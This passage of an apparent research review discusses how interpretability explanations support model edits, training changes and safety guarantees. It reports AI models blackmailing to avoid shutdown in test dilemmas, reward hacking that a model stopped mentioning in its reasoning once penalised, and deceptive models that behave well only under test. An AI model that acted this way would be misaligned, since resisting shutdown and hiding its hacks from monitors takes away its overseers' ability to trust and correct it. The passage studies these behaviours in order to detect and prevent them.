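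### Editing the weights

Circuits research seems better suited to interventions because it identifies parts of the network that engineers can change. An obvious plan is to find where a model stores a fact and edit the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it.

The researchers located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one of their prompts, about the Space Needle, the model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at one word position and measured how much of the probability returned. If most of it returns, those layers presumably carry the information that the Space Needle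 is in Seattle.

ROME changes a fact in a language model by rewriting one weight matrix so that the name of the subject leads to a different answer. Its developers chose which layer to edit from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues used ROME on 652 individual facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and found that edits did not work better in the layers where tracing located each fact. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

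The ROME result alone may not be a fair test of tracing, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

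They suggest that the model builds up information over many layers, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing can therefore correctly identify the layers that carry a fact in normal use and still be a poor guide to where a new fact should go.

Conversely, a successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a method for making the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a fixed vector to their output. The edit worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located there.

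Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for any set of heads. With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but 16 random heads often did just as well. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, they found five that each matched fine-tuning, none of which the probes had rated highly. The earlier advantage of the chosen heads seems to have come from the crude way the method edited them.

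Localisation can still help if it identifies what each part does as well as how much it affects the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) examines how models recall which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had found that some MLP layers look up the sport when the model reads the athlete's name, and that later components extract it for the answer. Guo and colleagues expected causal tracing to favour the later components, because these affect the output more directly. Editing them might change the usual answer but leave the model able to recall the original fact in another way.

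They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, changing which sport the models associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. All the edits used the same kind of fine-tuning, restricted to different parts of the network. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions to any meaningful extent, producing the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives did. The researchers then retrained each model on the original facts about half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited using tracing recovered up to 63% of the original facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers.

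This is a success for the mechanistic standard, because an account of the steps led to a prediction about prompts and retraining that the usual test of an edit would have missed. The evidence is still limited. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, it made little difference where they edited. On a second dataset of more varied facts, none of the edited models relearned much, so the retraining test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

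A more recent case shows how understanding the steps can help repair an edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied this kind of editing to models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit overlapped with but did not exactly match those that tracing identified, so they chose the layers by testing them. The edits worked for one-token answers but got worse as answers became longer.

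Suppose the edit changes Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami". Park and Jo had optimised the edit only with both words masked, but the model fills in one word first and then predicts the other with the first already in place. When they also optimised for these partly filled states, the edits worked much better. Knowing where the fact was would not have revealed this problem, because the location was already right.

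It is unclear how much of this applies beyond simple facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that facts are the easiest case to study, because they have a clear subject, relation and object. More encouragingly, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling particular attention heads can remove a whole capability. But a tendency such as deceiving users may not have one obvious place to edit or one right answer to insert.

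### Steering the activations

Anthropic's researchers often look for units that respond to a recognisable topic and then strengthen or suppress them. Researchers usually describe a unit by the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner show that two units can have nearly the same description and still do different things.

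Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of the active units responded to the word "green" and made words related to green more likely. Suppressing the first had no effect on the answer, while suppressing the second changed it from "Green" to "Red". They then looked at which later units each one connects to, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. The first unit mostly connects to units for colour codes in computer programs. The second connects to units for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green".

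This led to a prediction about a prompt they had not used. If the first unit is about colour codes, suppressing it should change the model's answer when someone asks for the code for green. When they suppressed it, the model gave the code for blue instead.

To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. In each group, only one unit changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the units by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the correct unit first, and guessing would average 0.5.

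| Information about each unit | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.355 corresponds to an average place of 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. This improvement is small and based on only ten groups. A ranking unrelated to steering would do this well about one time in ten. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, more like a talk at a lab meeting than a finished paper.

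The method may still be useful for choosing what to test. The researchers had several units related to desperation and a scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. One unit connected to later units about acting on desperation, and the others connected to units about discussing it. Strengthening the first made the model commit blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. An auditor with hundreds of similar-looking units and little time would benefit from even a moderately good way to choose which to test first.

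### Changing the training

A forecast is most valuable before a training run, because trying ten versions of a large run is expensive. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues made such forecasts in *Persona Vectors*. They started with a description of a trait, such as flattering the user, and had a model answer questions under instructions that either encouraged or discouraged it. The difference between the model's average activations in the two cases gives a direction for the trait, called the persona vector.

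The researchers used these directions to predict how fine-tuning would change two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Before training, they measured how far a dataset's answers lay along the direction for a trait, compared with the model's own answers. For example, if the model's own answers average 1 on the flattery direction and the training answers average 4, training will probably make the model more flattering. These measurements helped identify harmful datasets, including some whose individual examples looked harmless.

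They also measured how far training moved the model's activations along each trait's direction. This shift correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait after training, at 0.76 to 0.97. However, shifts along other traits' directions also correlated with the trait's strength, at 0.34 to 0.86, so the directions may partly measure how bad the training was in general.

More surprisingly, adding the flattery vector to the activations during fine-tuning made the model flatter people less afterwards. This is probably because training changes the weights only as much as needed to fit the data. If the vector already makes the model flatter people, the weights change less, and the flattery mostly disappears when the researchers remove the vector.

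Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in reverse in *Teaching Claude Why*. While training Claude on well-behaved answers, they added an instruction to be ruthless, and misbehaviour fell more than it would have without the instruction. The weights presumably had to change further to overcome it. One principle gives the direction of both effects, though not their size. Such a connection counts in a theory's favour under the unification standard, and here it also helps with an intervention.

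The main purpose of that research was to find out which safety training carries over to new situations. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

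They got the same improvement from a dataset about one twenty-eighth as large, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant answers thoughtfully but is never asked to act. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training directly on the dilemmas had improved results on the three tests but not on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave).

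No theory had predicted this pattern of results. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised that the advice dataset worked, and that adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat training helped even though the tools were no use for the task. Learning-dynamics theory can help predict which patterns a network learns first, but nobody has used it to predict whether training a model on advice about a copyright dispute will prevent blackmail.

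The researchers had an informal explanation that made some correct predictions. They suspected that where safety training had left gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. If so, changing what the model has learned about how AIs behave should improve its own behaviour without any training on the dilemmas. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They had expected this to work and give three reasons why. But there is no public record of how large an effect they expected, or of which other ideas they wrongly expected to work. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a full mechanistic explanation and that this limits their ability to predict what the methods will do elsewhere.

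The training data alone may not be enough to predict what training will do. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models can go through identical alignment training and end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An explanation of what training will do therefore has to account for the model's state beforehand, as Chen and colleagues did when they compared a dataset with the model's own answers.

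### Penalising a sign of the problem

Kutasov and colleagues point out that training directly on the dilemmas was risky because it made misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any released model, had a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. A penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning.

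During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. Someone who counted only the words would have thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

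In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the words stayed about as common as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks. The words had been a useful sign of hacking, but the model evidently didn't need to write them in order to hack. If it had, the penalty might have reduced the hacking too, because written reasoning can help a model carry out a plan.

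A purely predictive account based on the original model would have failed here. Before the penalty, the words might have predicted hacking very well, and a forecaster could have concluded that fewer words would mean fewer hacks. To foresee the result, the forecaster would have needed to know whether the words helped cause the hacking or only accompanied it. The predictive standard can cover this case only if it requires forecasts about what happens after the penalty.

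### Forecasts made before the intervention

Different kinds of explanation work well for different interventions. For changes to the input, running the network is usually a better way to find out what will happen than any kind of explanation. For changes to the activations or weights, mechanistic accounts have helped most when they described what a part of the network passes on to later parts, and much less when they only measured the part's importance. For changes to the training data, the best forecasts come from directions in the activations and from informal ideas about what the model has already learned. Learning-dynamics theory has the strongest quantitative results, but they mostly concern learning rates and the order in which networks learn things.

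In most of these comparisons, researchers reported their predictions after they knew the results. In a fairer test, forecasters would register their predictions first, and someone else would choose the interventions so that the forecasters couldn't pick only easy ones. Each forecaster would give a probability for every outcome that matters, including side effects. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A team that gives a 90% chance that an edit will stop a model from writing vulnerabilities scores 0.01 if the edit works and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

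The forecasts should also have to beat simple baselines. These could include assuming that nothing will change, assuming the same result as the most similar earlier intervention, and having a language model forecast from a plain description of the experiment. For edits to particular parts of a network, researchers should include equally large edits to random parts as a baseline, since Wang and Veitch found that these can work just as well. Karvonen and colleagues have already run a very similar test for changes to prompts, but nobody has done so on a large scale for changes to weights or training.

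A good first test could build on the research on Claude's training. Researchers could prepare perhaps twenty small datasets, some with examples of good behaviour, some with advice or stories, and some that only look relevant. Before any training, three groups would rank the datasets by their expected effect on a hidden audit. One group would use persona vectors, another would use learning-dynamics theory, and the third would only read the examples. If the third group did as well as the others, the theories would not yet help anyone choose safety training. If either of the other groups did clearly better, the next step would be to repeat the test on a larger model, where a mistaken forecast would do much more harm.

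## Which explanations can support a guarantee

A forecast that an edit will probably work is enough for choosing between two edits, but it may not be enough for releasing a model to millions of people, because a failure that occurs once in a million uses can still do great harm. Operators would like a guarantee before such a release. Whether an explanation can provide one depends partly on how much the guarantee has to cover.

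| Scope | Example of a claim | Usual way to support it |
|---|---|---|
| One input | The model writes secure code for this prompt | Run the model |
| Average over a distribution | It fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of users' prompts | Test a random sample |
| Every input in a stated set | It never fails on any prompt of up to four words | Check them all, or prove it |
| Conditions never tested | It will still write secure code when prompts give the year as 2031 | Know why it writes secure code now |

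The interaction theory's matching theorem is exact, but it covers only the masked versions of a single input, so each new input needs its own calculation. Most results about circuits are averages. For example, the names-task circuit's score doesn't establish how well the circuit performs on any one sentence or in another format. Results in learning mechanics are also averages, often over networks as well as inputs, so a particular network could be an exception.

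### What testing gives without an explanation

Suppose a model fails with probability p on prompts drawn at random from some distribution. The chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 trials, this is 5% when p is about 0.03%. Testers who see no failures in 10,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. For any large n, the corresponding upper bound is about 3/n.

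A failure rate of 0.03% allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a billion, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, and 10,000 rewordings of the same hundred requests are not. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.06%.

The bound still holds in a weaker form under a mild distribution shift. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, or 0.3%. But nothing limits the failure rate on prompts that could never have come up in testing, as in the earlier example where every test prompt gave the year as 2023.

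Statisticians can learn more from a limited number of trials by concentrating on rare failures, as in the extreme-value forecasts described earlier. Some of these methods need examples of the failure to start from, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding those examples can be a rare event.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Checking every possible input would remove the uncertainty, but is feasible only for tiny systems. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network's mechanism could replace most of the checking. Jason Gross came to the problem from software verification, having worked on the team that verified encryption code used for secure websites (AXRP interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, 2025).

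The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. Given 7, 12, 31 and 30, it puts more than three quarters of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so 31 gets the highest score.

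A proof then consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, and a theorem that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, for any network with this architecture. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

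| Type of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The first type runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. For the second, the researchers proved that a network of this kind must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones. For 7, 12, 31 and 30, these are the inputs that end in 30, contain 31 and use at most one other number from the list. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the researchers had to assume the worst about what they didn't check, such as the order of the numbers.

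The third type uses the fact that the head mostly ignores numbers well below the largest. The researchers consider the worst of these small numbers once instead of going through them all. They also have to bound sums without checking every combination, which can make the bounds much looser than necessary. Suppose a score has two parts, which are 10 and 0 in one situation and 0 and 10 in another. The total is always 10, but adding the worst value of each part gives 0. Moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst values avoids much of this looseness. This step alone raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

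Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the third type. They measured how much understanding each one used by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation. Checking every input explains nothing, so it leaves about a billion numbers, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each input. Shorter proofs generally left fewer. This is partly to be expected, because a proof that leaves fewer numbers to check has less to calculate.

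The second finding is more informative. Some of the shorter proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. This is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and proofs of the same type tended to give higher guarantees for the networks where it was more accurate. A mistake in the explanation therefore tends to show up as a lower guarantee, whereas many tests of circuits don't reveal such mistakes.

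Compact proofs also avoid the weakness of deriving a network's outputs from its weights one input at a time. They too start from the weights, but each proof covers millions of inputs at once by relying on what those inputs have in common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many explanatory virtues.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. The head's attention depends on a product of four matrices, each of which is close to a simple pattern. When the researchers replaced each matrix with its pattern and assumed the worst case for the leftover errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to a total of about 1 in size, but in the worst case they add up to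 100. Unless someone can prove that the errors partly cancel, the proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors cancel.

Later researchers have extended the method, but only to other small networks, far smaller than a large language model. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, whose account of group composition appeared earlier, proved that 45% of their networks were at least 95% accurate, and did so three times faster than by checking every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues bounded the behaviour of a network's MLP layer by treating its sum over neurons as an approximate integral.

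### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs. Drawing on that work, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that don't matter, and it is very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

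Yet almost everyone would estimate a tenth, because nobody knows of a pattern that favours any digit. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. In a heuristic explanation, researchers describe whatever structure they have found, then make an estimate as if everything else were random. If someone later finds more structure, the estimate changes. Gabriel Wu applied this approach to the networks that pick the largest number, approximating the errors instead of assuming the worst. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

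Without a proof, researchers need another way to judge an explanation. ARC proposes measuring how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation and adding the number of coincidences noted in the explanation, with both counted in bits. One example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, one for each possible input. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation but reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half reduces the total to 23 bits, all of them from the explanation, because "A or not A" is always true and no surprise remains.

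By this measure, a list of everything a network has memorised is a poor explanation if a shorter explanation accounts for the same behaviour, but good enough if none does. The total resembles the trade-off between fit and complexity in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, with the relative weight of the two fixed.

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸. Researchers could estimate this from about three million samples, whereas sampling until a catastrophe occurred would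 take about 10¹⁸.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden trigger causes all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic" in a different sense from the mechanistic standard. The explanation can be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because a program will use it instead of a person. But the program's estimates must not depend on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, while a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would use the observed outputs for those hundred inputs and an average of 0 for the rest, until someone found a structural reason to expect otherwise. This makes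 sense if a model might behave well only when tested, though it is a strange way to treat most evidence.

Someone could also cheat by offering the network's average output as the explanation. ARC responds by requiring a single explanation to support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Unification theorists respond similarly to the circular explanation "P, therefore P".

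### Experiments on rare outputs

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods for estimating the probability that a small language model would choose a particular next word, when that word was too rare to show up in a sample. One method searched for inputs that made the word more likely, then corrected for the search. Another fitted a distribution to the numbers the model computes on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare word. The search method did better, but according to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that look inside the model still beat simple sampling.

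ARC's main result since then is stronger, but it concerns much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights, as they are before training. They assumed the inputs follow a bell curve and estimated each network's average output without running the network.

The method starts with the mean and variance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. For example, one common step sets negative numbers to zero. If its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its outputs average 0.399. After a few layers the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks cumulants, which measure lopsidedness and other departures from a bell curve. Tracking cumulants up to order K in a network n units wide gives a squared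 error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

For any fixed number of layers, their best method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. In networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it was usually 10 to 100 times more efficient, and its advantage was larger for rare outputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling 5,695 times would miss an event that rare about 99% of the time and so estimate its probability as zero.

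A developer who trains a model only on sampled inputs may never see its worst failure, so training may not discourage it. If the developer could estimate the probability of that failure from the weights, training could reduce that probability directly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested a harmless version of this idea by training one small network to imitate another using only their estimates. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

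The method isn't yet useful for safety. Its advantage shrinks as layers are added, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The theorem bounds only the average error over random networks, not the error for any particular one. Trained networks also differ from random ones, because training can make a few unusual patterns very important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a plan to find these patterns during training and pass them to the estimator as "advice", but nobody yet knows how to do this in general. ARC has also started a contest to improve estimates for random networks, and the contest page on AIcrowd describes the problem for trained ones as "remarkably hard".

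ARC's researchers have another reason to study training as well as the finished network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer points out that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, but a record of how training produced them might still reveal what they do.

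A more ambitious hope is that explanations will predict behaviour in untested conditions. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. If researchers knew why its answers were accurate during training, they could predict that it would start lying once it thought training was over. Christiano is confident that networks have explanations of this kind, but he puts the chance that finding them is about as easy as training the network below 50%. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

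Even a successful heuristic estimate would not be a guarantee by itself, because unlike a proof, it can be badly wrong if someone has overlooked a piece of structure. The natural way to gain confidence is to check the estimates on many networks where the right answer is known. That would be good evidence, but it assumes that the next network resembles the earlier ones, and ARC is trying to avoid that kind of assumption.

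### Formal guarantees and their assumptions

Other researchers still think that proofs are worth pursuing, partly because they don't plan to prove everything about a network's internals. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
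- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Proofs are attractive because they cover every case in their stated scope, including cases nobody has thought to test. Software engineers already verify some critical programs this way. The developer also may not need to explain the AI. If the AI writes a program together with a proof that the program never reads beyond its allotted memory, a simple checker can confirm the proof even if nobody knows how the AI produced them. Approaches like this avoid compounding errors inside the network.

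Critics reply that the specification or the world model may be wrong. Both were trivial to get right for the networks that pick the largest number, because the right answer is obvious and there are only 16.8 million possible inputs. It is much harder to define mathematically what it means for a chatbot not to help someone make a weapon, or to describe everything a user might do with its answers. Even for secure code, a proof that rules out every known type of vulnerability does not cover undiscovered types.

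Even a small doubt about the world model can greatly weaken the guarantee from a very strong proof. Suppose engineers prove that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a billion if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The best overall bound they can give is then about 1%. Lowering the proven bound to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the overall bound.

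Supporters can answer that world models can include uncertainty and cautious assumptions, and that writing the assumptions down lets other people criticise them. These are real advantages over a test suite with unstated assumptions. I think the critics are right about open-ended uses such as general conversation, but the proposal looks much more promising for narrow tasks, such as checking that a program cannot leak a password through a known route.

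ARC's approach faces the same difficulty, since the quantity it estimates must also be precisely defined. In the example with three conditions, a tiny probability that the detector reports a catastrophe is reassuring only if the detector recognises catastrophes. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. Winer describes the question of what to align an AI to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

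### Interpretability as one layer of evidence

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team behind *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, thinks researchers should expect less of explanations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither looking inside a model nor watching its behaviour can reliably catch an AI that deceives its developers. Current tools account for only part of what a network computes, so finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none. A capable deceiver would also behave well in tests. Nanda recommends using both methods, because each may catch what the other misses.

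A second safety check helps less if it tends to miss the same models as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an examination of their activations misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of deceptive models get past both. But if every model that can fool the tests can also fool the examination, 10% still get through. An explanation of why each method fails could show whether the same models are likely to escape both.

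Nanda's position seems right about present tools, because circuits often turn out to be incomplete and many explanations can fit the same network. But this doesn't show that better explanations are impossible. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and regards ARC's work as a backup for that case. People can accept Nanda's advice about what to use now and still want someone to attempt ARC's more ambitious project.

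### Where explanations enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument for AI: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system can be trusted even though it is able to cause harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

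Suppose a company claims that its coding model will insert vulnerabilities in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks over the next six months. Its main evidence is 30,000 random test tasks without a failure, which supports this rate with 95% confidence. The argument also requires that real tasks will resemble the test tasks, that the grader would have noticed a vulnerability, and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

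More testing of the same kind can't establish any of these claims, but explanations can help with some of them. If researchers find the part of the model that controls whether it writes insecure code and show that this part doesn't respond to dates, they have reason to expect the test results to hold next year. If they suppress the model's awareness of being tested and the failure rate stays at zero, the third claim becomes more plausible. Neither result makes the whole argument a proof, because researchers could have missed a second mechanism.

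Explanations may be more useful for showing that a safety case is wrong. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, then argue that it is unable to cause a certain kind of harm. Low scores on a test of that knowledge seem to support this argument. But Shone and Dunlap examined models after this kind of "unlearning" for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining the models' neurons helped show how. Good evidence that the knowledge is still there is enough to defeat the claim of inability, but failing to find it wouldn't prove that it was gone.

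The debate would advance if someone could estimate the rate of rare failures in a trained network without first seeing it fail. A fair test could use twenty language models, some with hidden triggers for failure and some without. Their builders would know how often each trigger occurs under a stated distribution of prompts, perhaps once in ten million. Other researchers would get the weights, a record of the training and enough computation for 10,000 runs, but not the triggers. Someone who only sampled prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a given trigger, so they would almost always estimate its failure rate as zero.

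If the researchers estimated most of the failure rates to within a factor of ten and didn't report triggers in the clean models, the builders could then make the triggers common and ask for new estimates before anyone ran the models. Accurate new estimates would be strong evidence that explanations can support claims about untested conditions, at least for models like these. A compact proof with a useful bound for a network of several layers trained on ordinary text would weaken ARC's case that proof is too strict.

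Failure on networks much smaller than frontier models would count against the ambitious approaches. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 weights that still lack a full interpretation, so researchers can test their methods without a frontier model. Winer says that continued failure to handle structure in simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
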